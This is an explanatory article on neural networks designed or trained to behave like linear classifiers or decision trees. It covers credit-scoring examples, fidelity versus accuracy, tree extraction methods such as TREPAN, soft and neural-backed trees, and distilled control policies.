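# Deep networks built to behave like linear classifiers or decision trees

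## Linear classifiers, decision trees and what it means to mimic them

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into a prediction through many layers of arithmetic. It may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and reading them explains very little about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Linear classifiers and decision trees are older and simpler, and people can usually follow them. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) dates the first attempts to combine networks with trees to the early 1990s. Researchers have since designed or trained many networks whose decisions a person can read, at least in part, as a weighted sum or a short series of tests.

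Lenders are among those with a practical interest in this. US supervisors expect a bank to check that the effect of each feature in a model agrees with business knowledge. For instance, a worse credit score should raise the predicted chance of default. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), of the model-risk department at the bank Wells Fargo, wrote in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* that the difficulty of checking this in deep networks had been a major obstacle to using them for credit risk.

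### A linear classifier

Suppose a lender predicts default from three features: annual income in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes on debt payments) and the number of late payments in the past two years. These are raw features, meaning the inputs as the user supplies them, before any learned transformation. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. With invented coefficients, the formula might be

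score = −0.02 × income + 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.6 × late payments − 1.5

and the lender declines anyone who scores above zero. The amount that a feature adds to the score, coefficient times value, is its contribution. For one applicant the sum looks like this:

| | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 60 | −0.02 | −1.2 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 0.05 | +2.0 |
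| Late payments | 2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Score | | | +0.5 |

The lender declines. Logistic regression, a very common classifier of this type, also converts the score s, called the logit, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), which here gives a 62 percent chance of default. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

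The applicant can use the table to work out what would change the decision. With one fewer late payment, the score would be −0.1 and the loan would be approved. Cutting the debt ratio by more than ten points would also be enough. The coefficients are the same for everybody, so the same arithmetic works for the next applicant. Comparing the coefficients with each other can be misleading, because their sizes depend on the units. If income were measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its coefficient would be −0.00002, but its contribution would still be −1.2.

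### A decision tree

A decision tree for the same lender could be this:

- More than one late payment?
  - Yes: is the debt ratio above 35 percent? If so, decline; otherwise approve.
  - No: is the debt ratio above 50 percent? If so, decline; otherwise approve.

The applicant above has two late payments and a debt ratio of 40 percent, and the tree's output is again "decline." But no test in the tree uses income, so an income of $500,000 would not change the result, whereas in the linear formula any income above $85,000 would have outweighed the other factors.

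Each test here compares one feature with a threshold. Such a tree is called axis-aligned because, on a graph of debt ratio against income, each of these tests is a line parallel to one of the axes. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Some authors call such trees "multivariate", but Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (1994), prefer "oblique" because "multivariate" also covers tests with curved boundaries. The linear classifier above is an oblique tree with one test and two leaves (the end points that hold the answers). For applicants with two late payments, its boundary is the sloping line debt ratio = 6 + 0.4 × income. An axis-aligned tree can follow that line only in steps, such as a cutoff of 26 percent for incomes from 40 to 60 and 34 percent for incomes from 60 to 80. An oblique tree may therefore need far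 fewer leaves, but Murthy and colleagues caution that it may hold more information because each test is more complex.

Oblique trees are also harder to find. Tree-growing programs usually work greedily from the top. They score candidate tests by how well each separates the classes, keep the best, split the data and repeat on each part. For n examples with d features, there are at most n·d distinct axis-aligned splits but up to 2^d · C(n, d) oblique ones, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d examples from n. With 1,000 applicants and three features, those limits are 3,000 and about 1.3 billion. Finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

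Both trees so far are hard trees, which send each input down a single branch. A soft tree sends every input down every branch with some probability. Two late payments might put 70 percent of an applicant's weight on the "yes" side and 30 percent on the "no" side. The output is the average of the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because a hard tree can't recover from a wrong decision at one branch, but it also means that no single path explains a soft tree's answer.

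### Why people call both readable

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan score qualifies because it takes a minute to work out on paper. For trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, which can be much smaller. A tree ten tests deep may have 1,024 leaves, but classifying any one applicant takes only ten tests.

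Lipton pairs simulatability with decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this requirement, unlike one that tests "feature 217". Because simulatability depends on a model's size and decomposability on the choice of features, Lipton doubts that linear models and trees are inherently readable. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) accordingly praise only sparse linear models, in which most coefficients are zero. One of their examples, modelled on the scores doctors use to rate a patient's risk, also restricts the coefficients to whole numbers.

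### What a network adds

Like the linear classifier, each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the total, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets out. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The most common activation function in the work on linear formulas is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

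A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show what the bend does:

h₁ = ReLU(debt ratio − 0.5 × income)
h₂ = ReLU(late payments − 1)
logit = 0.08 × h₁ + 0.6 × h₂ − 1

For the applicant above, h₁ is 10, h₂ is 1 and the logit is 0.4. Both neurons are active, so the ReLUs have no effect and the logit equals −0.04 × income + 0.08 × debt ratio + 0.6 × late payments − 1.6. If the income rises to 100, the sum inside h₁ turns negative and h₁ becomes zero. The logit is then 0.6 × late payments − 1.6, with no terms for income or debt ratio.

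The gradient of an output with respect to the inputs lists the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A linear classifier's gradient is its coefficients. In the small network, the gradient is (−0.04, 0.08, 0.6) for the applicant on 60 and (0, 0, 0.6) for the one on 100. A network with one output per class has a gradient for each output, and the Jacobian is the table that stacks these gradients, one per row. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying each input by its entry in the gradient and adding the results gives the output. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) takes this identity from Srinivas and Fleuret. With biases, the output also includes a constant, which is −1.6 for the applicant on 60.

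A model is locally linear around an input if one linear formula describes it well throughout a neighbourhood of that input. If the first applicant's debt ratio falls from 40 to 30, the logit drops by 0.8, exactly as the formula predicts, but a further fall has no effect.

Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights and biases. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, gives the 62 percent prediction a loss of 0.47 if the applicant defaults and 0.97 if the applicant repays. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. Developers often add a regularisation penalty, so that training minimises loss + λ × penalty, where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe the two standard choices: an L1 penalty,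 on the absolute sizes of the weights, pushes some of them to nearly zero, while an L2 penalty, on their squares, tends to keep them all but makes them small. Penalties can also be designed to favour other properties, such as being easy to describe.

### Explanations computed afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was not designed to supply one. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model with few features to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), credits each feature with the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all orders of revealing the features.

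SHAP values are easy to confuse with contributions. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, while its contribution is the coefficient times the value itself. If the average applicant earns 80, the income of 60 has a SHAP value of +0.4, although its contribution in the table is −1.2.

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one. Sudjianto and Zhang regard LIME and SHAP as approximations with many pitfalls, and think a bank will find it easier to defend an inherently interpretable model to a regulator.

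### Three ways for a network to mimic a simple model

Post-hoc methods take the network as it comes. Researchers who want a closer match have changed the network, or the way they train it.

Researchers can train a deep network so that a simple model approximates it well. The training objective might include a penalty that grows with the number of tests a tree needs to reproduce the network's outputs. The network still makes the predictions, and the tree is a surrogate that may not match the network's prediction for any given applicant. In the 1990s, researchers began extracting trees from ordinary trained networks. Those trees are surrogates too, but the networks were not trained to be easy to approximate.

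A different approach is to have the network compute its output through a linear formula whose coefficients it works out afresh for each input:

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

Here x is the list of features, w(x) the list of coefficients for that input and b(x) the constant. This is an input-dependent linear model, also called "dynamic linear", "pseudo-linear" or "mesomorphic". Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, present it as a generalisation of linear regression, and the self-explaining networks of 2018 are an early case. The contributions and the constant add up to the output exactly, so there is no approximation error. But very different coefficients can be exact at the same input. A coefficient of 0.25 on late payments and zero on everything else also gives our applicant a score of 0.5, and so does a coefficient of 1/120 on income alone.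 Ji and colleagues therefore stress that such coefficients need constraints before they mean anything. Local linearity is one candidate, since it ties the coefficients to what happens when the input changes.

Finally, the network can contain a tree whose tests are parts of the network and whose leaves are its outputs. Designers usually make the tests soft during training, because the output of a hard test is flat except at a sudden jump. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to improve the test. How much a reader learns from such a tree depends on what it tests. With images, the tree often tests features that earlier layers have learned, so a reader can trace an image's path through the tree but may not know what the tests along it measure.

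### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom the prediction matches what happened. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the simple model's outputs match the network's. Suppose a network is right about 90 of 100 applicants and a tree agrees with the network on 90 of the 100. The tree's accuracy is 100 percent if the ten disagreements fall on the network's ten mistakes, and 80 percent if they all fall on cases the network got right.

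Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a network can become less accurate as it agrees more with the model it copies. Knowledge distillation trains a "student" network to copy the outputs of a "teacher". On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, they gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. As they added artificial images to the student's training data, its agreement with the teacher rose and its accuracy fell. The student had started out more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it was a poor copy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with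 its teacher and its performance.

High fidelity can also arise without copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 percent of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70 percent, because both are often right. Their control is to train a second student on a different teacher and see whether it agrees with the original teacher just as often. A similar control would work for a tree, by growing another tree on the true outcomes and comparing the fidelity of the two.

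Rare outcomes inflate fidelity further. In the mortgage data that Sudjianto and Zhang used, fewer than 1 percent of cases were defaults before they balanced the sample. A tree that approves everybody would have 99 percent fidelity to a network that declines one applicant in a hundred. One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each class. The catalogue of evaluation methods kept by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes this measure and, for surrogates meant to explain a single prediction, fidelity on inputs close to the one being explained.

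Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, and each test of it measures something slightly different. An explanation can have perfect fidelity on a dataset and still be unfaithful. For example, if every applicant with several late payments also has a high debt ratio, and nobody else does, then a network that responds only to late payments and a tree that tests only the debt ratio will agree on every applicant. But if an applicant paid down debt because of what the tree showed, the network's output would not change.

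## Decision trees extracted from trained networks, from 1996

When real data can't show whether a decision tree and a network rely on the same features, a researcher can invent new cases and run the network on them. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) makes such cases central to TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained network.

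### TREPAN

TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, submitting examples and recording the class that the network outputs for each. It never inspects the weights, so it works on networks of any design and on classifiers that are not networks. It starts by replacing the true label of every training example with the network's output, so that the tree learns to copy the network's decisions, including mistakes such as approving a loan that later went bad.

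Ordinary tree-growing programs have fewer examples to work with further down the tree, because each split divides them. TREPAN generates more to make up the difference. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. If only 40 real applicants had more than one late payment and a debt ratio above 35 percent, it would generate 960 more who met both conditions and label them with the network. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data.

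The invented applicants can therefore include people with many late payments and little debt, even if no real applicant is like that. Such examples would show if a network ignores the debt ratio, but they can also lead the tree to waste tests on cases that never arise. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, ran TREPAN with and without generated examples on six tasks. The generated examples clearly improved fidelity on real test data for three tasks and made little difference for two. They made it considerably worse for the sixth, a telephone dataset whose features depend strongly on one another.

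Each TREPAN test is an m-of-n expression, which is true if at least m of its n conditions hold. A 2-of-3 test might require two of the following: more than one late payment, a debt ratio above 40 percent, an income below $50,000. To decide where to add the next test, TREPAN scores each node n by

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree matches the network. A node with a reach of 20 percent and a fidelity of 70 percent scores 0.06, so it comes before one with a reach of 5 percent and a fidelity of 50 percent, which scores 0.025. A node stays a leaf if nearly all the examples there have the same class. Craven and Shavlik also capped the trees at 15 internal nodes (the nodes that hold tests).

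Their networks were small by later standards, with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons. For comparison they ran C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, on the true labels. The figures are percentages on test examples:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
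| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Some of their fidelity to the networks would have arisen without any copying, as in Stanton and colleagues' example of unrelated models. Given the gap in accuracy between the C4.5 trees and the heart-disease networks, the two could have agreed on at most 86.5 percent of cases, compared with 94.1 percent for TREPAN's trees. For promoters the limit was 93.8 percent, and a tree grown with no access to the network might have agreed with it as often as TREPAN's did.

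The trees were also compact by node count, averaging 10 internal nodes on the protein-coding task, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees. But a single m-of-n test can use many features. In Craven's thesis, the promoter trees had about 12 internal nodes and more than 100 feature references, while C4.5's had 7 of each.

### Frosst and Hinton's soft tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a soft tree as the copy. They fixed its size in advance and trained all its tests together by gradient descent. At each internal node i, the probability that an input x takes the right-hand branch is

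p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) is the function that logistic regression applies to its score. The weights w_i, which Frosst and Hinton call a filter, cover every raw feature, so each test is a soft version of an oblique one. The number β sets how sharp the test is. If the weighted sum plus the constant b_i comes to 0.85, the input goes right with probability 0.70 when β is 1 and 0.85 when β is 2.

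The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there. If the next node has a probability of 0.6 for the branch to a particular leaf, the path probability of that leaf is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Each leaf ℓ has a list of class probabilities Q^ℓ, which is the same for every input. The tree learns a score φ for each class at each leaf and converts the scores into probabilities:

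Q^ℓ_k = e^(φ^ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(φ^ℓ_j)

Training lowers the cross-entropy between each leaf's probabilities and a target distribution T, weighted by the path probability P^ℓ(x):

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q^ℓ_k

Frosst and Hinton describe this loss in words, but their printed formula also takes a logarithm of the double sum, which is undefined because the sum is negative.

The network affects the tree's training through the target T, which Frosst and Hinton made by combining the true labels with the network's output probabilities. With true labels alone, the target for a picture of a 3 would be 100 percent "3". For an untidy 3, the network might give 12 percent to "8", so the tree learns from a single image something about how the two digits resemble each other.

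A further penalty favours an even split between each node's two branches, averaged over the inputs that reach the node. Without it, some nodes ended up sending nearly every input the same way, which leaves the gradient close to zero and stalls learning. The penalty's strength halves at each level down the tree, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom, where a node handles only a few classes.

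Frosst and Hinton tested a tree of depth 8 on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits:

| Model | Test accuracy on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|
| Soft tree, true labels only | 94.45 |
| Soft tree, with the network's outputs | 96.76 |
| Network | 99.21 |

Training on the network's outputs closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. On a dataset of letters described by simple measurements, it closed less of the gap, raising a depth-9 tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, while the group of networks that supplied the outputs reached 95.9 percent.

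Averaging over all the leaves made the soft tree slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton therefore took the answer from the single most probable leaf, which reduces the explanation at depth 8 to eight filters. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so those eight filters still contain 6,272 weights. That is too many to work through by hand, but people can view the filters as pictures. In a smaller tree, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter highlighted the two areas where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8.

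Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. The tree's filters then explain the decisions people receive, but they are poor evidence about the network, because Frosst and Hinton describe the tree as working in a completely different way.

Hard trees that test one pixel at a time do much worse on the same images. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained such trees to predict the logits of a network with 99.25 percent accuracy. At depth 10 the tree reached 86.55 percent, about two points more than a tree trained on the labels. They considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to understand. Removing the depth limit raised accuracy only to 88.28 percent, so that tree must have disagreed with the network on about 11 percent of the images.

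### Copying control policies

Much recent work on extraction concerns policies, the rules a controller uses to pick an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy by trial and error from a reward. Each action affects which states come next, which makes copying a policy difficult in a way that copying a digit classifier is not. A few wrong actions may do no harm, or they may lead to states that the tree handles badly.

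In 1996, Craven extracted a decision tree from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The tree had four internal nodes and chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 percent of states. Most disagreements occurred in states where the network's values for stopping and continuing were about equal, so they should have had little effect on performance.

Extracted trees match their networks less closely on harder tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On two simulated walking and running robots, the trees scored 1,815 and 5,023, while the networks scored 3,917 and 8,898. Ringer and Tokic attribute this gap to the limit on leaves. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf also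 can't reproduce a smoothly varying force. In the pole-balancing experiments of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the network holds the pole upright, while the tree keeps it swinging within a small range.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees mainly so that software could check them. In their main simulation, five drones exchange messages and try to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid without colliding. Each drone's tree matched the network's action in 91.2 percent of held-out cases at depth 10 and 97.9 percent at depth 15, where it had about 1,800 internal nodes. Increasing the depth to 20 raised the match only to 98.3 percent, with about 4,200 nodes. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that human auditors read excerpts of 8 to 15 nodes that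 lead to collision-prone leaves.

Besides the 14 raw observations, these trees tested hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and the other drones' messages, which the network also receives. With the raw observations alone, fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2 percent. The added inputs accounted for the rest of the trees' fidelity.

The checking software calculated a 0.3 percent probability of a collision for the trees, compared with 0.2 percent in simulations of the networks. The probability of capturing all the targets was 43.8 percent for the trees and 48.2 percent for the networks. High fidelity could not have guaranteed such close results. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound adds the number of steps times the rate of disagreement to the tree's failure probability. Here the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, and a bound above 1 places no limit on a probability. In the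 simulations, 68 percent of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7 percent within two squares of another drone, which may be why the collision rates differed so little.

In Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, a decision tree did better than the much larger network it was extracted from. The task was to keep a simulated power grid running by switching how its parts connect, with 219 possible actions. The tree had 100 leaves. It picked the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent. In 100 trial runs, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks 59 times and the network 37 times. The mean reward was 5,584 for the tree and 4,530 for the network.

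Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They trained the tree only on states in which at least one power line was above 85 percent of its capacity. The policy was unusually easy to compress because the network mostly chose between two actions in those states. One leaf of the tree covered 89.6 percent of the samples. The 99.9 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how a rule that always chose that leaf's action would score.

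The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree mostly tested which parts of the grid were connected to each other. An engineer could therefore use the tree to learn a good way to run this grid and still be wrong about what the network responded to.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) copied policies for Atari games, and a copy's fidelity did not reliably indicate how well it played. A logistic regression with 82.9 percent fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7 percent fidelity outscored its network at Road Runner.

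### Why the copy is large or inexact

Suppose a network has learned a boundary that runs along the diagonal of a square graph of debt ratio against income, and applicants are spread evenly over the square. A tree can divide income into k equal bands and use one debt-ratio cutoff in each. This tree has 2k leaves and disagrees with the network on 1/(4k) of applicants. It needs 50 leaves for 99 percent fidelity and 500 for 99.9 percent. If the boundary depends on three features, halving the disagreement in this way takes four times as many leaves.

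Ordinary training does not discourage diagonal boundaries. The loss depends on the predictions, and a network can represent a diagonal boundary as easily as one parallel to an axis. Deeper networks can also have curved boundaries. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well small surrogate models matched networks of increasing depth around individual inputs. The fidelity of axis-aligned trees levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three layers.

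*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) frames the choice as minimising the mismatch with the network plus λ times the complexity of the copy, the same form as regularised training. A larger λ gives a smaller, less exact tree. Craven saw this trade-off most clearly on NETtalk, a task of pronouncing written English, where fidelity rose steadily with the size of the tree. Oblique tests, like Frosst and Hinton's filters, only move some of the complexity from the number of nodes into the tests.

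Even a large tree is usually not guaranteed to match the network beyond the examples used to check it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most surrogates have to agree with the original model only on a finite set of cases. Some models can be copied exactly. For example, a single tree can reproduce a random forest, a collection of trees that vote, on every possible input.

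Li and colleagues report that fitting a tree to a neural network after ordinary training usually gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. But networks with similar accuracy on the same task can differ in how closely a small tree can match them. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Sparsity* that TREPAN takes the network as fixed. They instead add a penalty during training that favours networks a small tree can describe.

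## Decision trees built into networks, from 2015

A network trained so that a small decision tree can approximate it still makes its predictions without that tree. If the tree is instead part of the network and produces the output, there is no need to check how faithfully it copies the network. It is still difficult to work out what the test at each node measures, and to train hard tests, which send each input down only one branch.

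### Learned features and raw features

Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, replaced the last layer of an image classifier with a forest of soft trees. An image x takes the left branch at node n with probability

d_n(x) = σ(f_n(x))

where σ is the logistic function and f_n(x) is one output of a deep convolutional network, a type that passes small learned filters over the picture. The leaves hold fixed class probabilities, as in Frosst and Hinton's later tree, and the forest averages the outputs of its trees.

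Kontschieder and colleagues aimed for accuracy. They tested their networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose true class is missing from a model's five best guesses. Seven networks with forests had a combined error of 6.38 percent, compared with 6.67 percent for the best version of GoogLeNet, the network they had modified. But the trees explain little, because each test depends on the whole deep network. When an image goes left at a node, a reader learns only that one of the network's outputs was high. The assignment of outputs to nodes is also arbitrary.

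For tables of data, Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, built a tree that tests raw features. Their network sorts each feature into bins with trainable cut points. For a feature between 0 and 1 with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, it computes three scores:

x, 2x − 0.33, 3x − 0.99

The value goes in the bin with the largest score. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51, so it goes in the middle bin. To make this trainable, the network divides the scores by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The middle bin gets 37 percent of the total at a temperature of 1, 72 percent at 0.1 and practically 100 percent at 0.01.

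Every combination of bins is a leaf, so with one cut point per feature, 10 features give 1,024 leaves and 20 give more than a million. For datasets with more than 12 features, Yang and colleagues trained ten trees, each on ten random features, and combined their predictions by voting. They acknowledge that this makes the model harder to interpret. On a dataset with 54 features, the combined trees were correct 49.0 percent of the time, compared with 93.9 percent for an ordinary decision tree.

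On Haberman's Survival, a medical dataset with three features, the new tree was 70.9 percent accurate, compared with 66.1 percent for the ordinary tree. In all ten training runs, the new tree used only the third feature, while the ordinary tree relied most on the first. Each tree correctly shows its own tests, but a doctor couldn't tell from either one which feature matters most for survival.

### A tree made from the last layer's weights

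Neural-Backed Decision Trees return to images and learned features, with an attempt to give the nodes meanings. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, start from an ordinary trained classifier. Its last layer has a list of weights w_k for each class k. The logit of the class is the inner product ⟨w_k, z⟩, where z is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the image. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.)

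Classes with similar weights tend to get similar logits, so Wan and colleagues use the weights to build the hierarchy. They scale every w_k to the same length, then cluster the classes by repeatedly joining the closest classes or groups until one group is left. The order of the joins gives the tree, with one class at each leaf. Each internal node gets a list of weights n_i, the average of the lists for the classes beneath it.

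At node i, the probability of moving to child j is the softmax of the children's inner products:

p(j | i) = e^⟨n_j, z⟩ / Σ_c e^⟨n_c, z⟩

where c runs over the children of i. Hard inference moves to the likelier child at each node. Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the largest product.

A node's weight vector is the average of the weight vectors of the classes beneath it, so its score is the mean of those classes' logits. Wan and colleagues' program therefore needs only the logits to run the tree. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog, 2.5 for ship and 2.4 for plane, and the tree first separates the two animals from the two vehicles. The network's answer is "cat". The animals have a mean of 2 and the vehicles 2.45, so hard inference goes to the vehicles and ends at "ship". Soft inference multiplies the probabilities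 along each path, which gives cat 0.39 × 0.88 = 0.34 and ship 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.32, so its answer is also "cat". Its explanation would be "animal, then cat", although the tree gave "animal" a probability of only 39 percent.

Ordinary training separates the classes from one another but does nothing to separate the groups. Wan and colleagues therefore add a tree supervision loss, the cross-entropy between the true label and the tree's path probabilities:

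L = β_t × cross-entropy(network) + ω_t × cross-entropy(tree)

The weight ω_t starts at zero because the class weights w_k are meaningless early in training. It then rises steadily while β_t falls. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 (a widely used image network) was 75.9 percent accurate. A tree built from it without the extra loss reached 61.9 percent, so the hierarchy poorly matched how the original network classified images. With the extra loss, the tree reached 77.1 percent.

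With larger networks, the results in percent were:

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.62 | 97.55 | 97.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.09 | 82.97 | 82.21 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65 | 67.72 | 64.39 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23 | 76.60 | – |

These figures were an advance in 2020, because earlier trees had usually reduced accuracy considerably. Wan and colleagues reported a 15-point lead over the best earlier tree on ImageNet, but most of it came from using a newer network. Their tree scored 61.26 percent with a ResNet18, and the earlier method had scored 61.29 percent with the older AlexNet. The gain on CIFAR-100 came mainly from the extra training loss. The same large network scored 82.87 percent when trained with that loss but run without the tree.

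### What the nodes measure

Training does not assign concepts such as "animal" to the nodes, so Wan and colleagues name them afterwards using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Each node gets the most specific term that covers every class beneath it. If the classes are dog and cat, the label is "mammal". The researchers acknowledge that WordNet has no entry for many things that images can share, such as the watery background in images of fish and boats.

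To test a label, they show the node images from classes that the network never saw in training and count how many take the branch the label predicts. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, the label "animal or vehicle" predicted the branch correctly for 80 to 95 percent of these images. Labels lower in the tree did worse. With a ResNet18, "carnivore or ungulate" was right 67.8 percent of the time, and "placental or vertebrate" was right 54.9 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

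Some errors show what the nodes respond to. The network sent 88 percent of seashore photographs, which contained no vehicles, to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles with a blue context, mostly to "ship". A user who read "vehicle" in the explanation would not have guessed that the node was partly testing for water. The hierarchy also varies with the network. The hierarchy from a network with 97.6 percent accuracy separated animals from vehicles, while the one from a smaller network with 93.6 percent accuracy grouped frogs and cats with aeroplanes.

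### The human studies

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizeable mistake. In three surveys with CIFAR-10 images, they compared the tree with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction.

In the survey closest to that definition, people saw three images and had to pick the one that was misclassified. They got an explanation for each image without the final prediction, which for the tree meant a path such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)" with the last step removed. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps and class probabilities. Random guessing would have found about 200, so the tree gave people only a small advantage over chance. Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better, but the ratio is that large because the saliency group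 did much worse than chance. The survey did put the tree at a disadvantage, because it hid the last step, where about 37 percent of the tree's errors happened.

Another survey used images so blurred that people classified only 27.2 percent correctly without help. They were then shown the tree's prediction with its path and the original network's prediction with a saliency map. The two predictions always disagreed, with each right for 30 percent of the images and both wrong for the other 40 percent. People's accuracy rose to 42.5 percent, and they sided with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but the tree was right no more often than the network, so its accuracy did not justify the additional agreement.

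The last survey asked people which explanation they would trust when both models gave the same answer. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9 percent chose the tree, and the figure was 73.5 percent for misclassified images. People thus found the tree's path more convincing than a heat map even when the path led to the wrong class, which is close to the opposite of spotting mistakes.

### Why hard tests are difficult to train

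Hard inference makes the path a complete account of how the tree reached its answer, but it lowered the accuracy of Wan and colleagues' tree on TinyImageNet by more than three points. Gradient descent can't train hard tests directly, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

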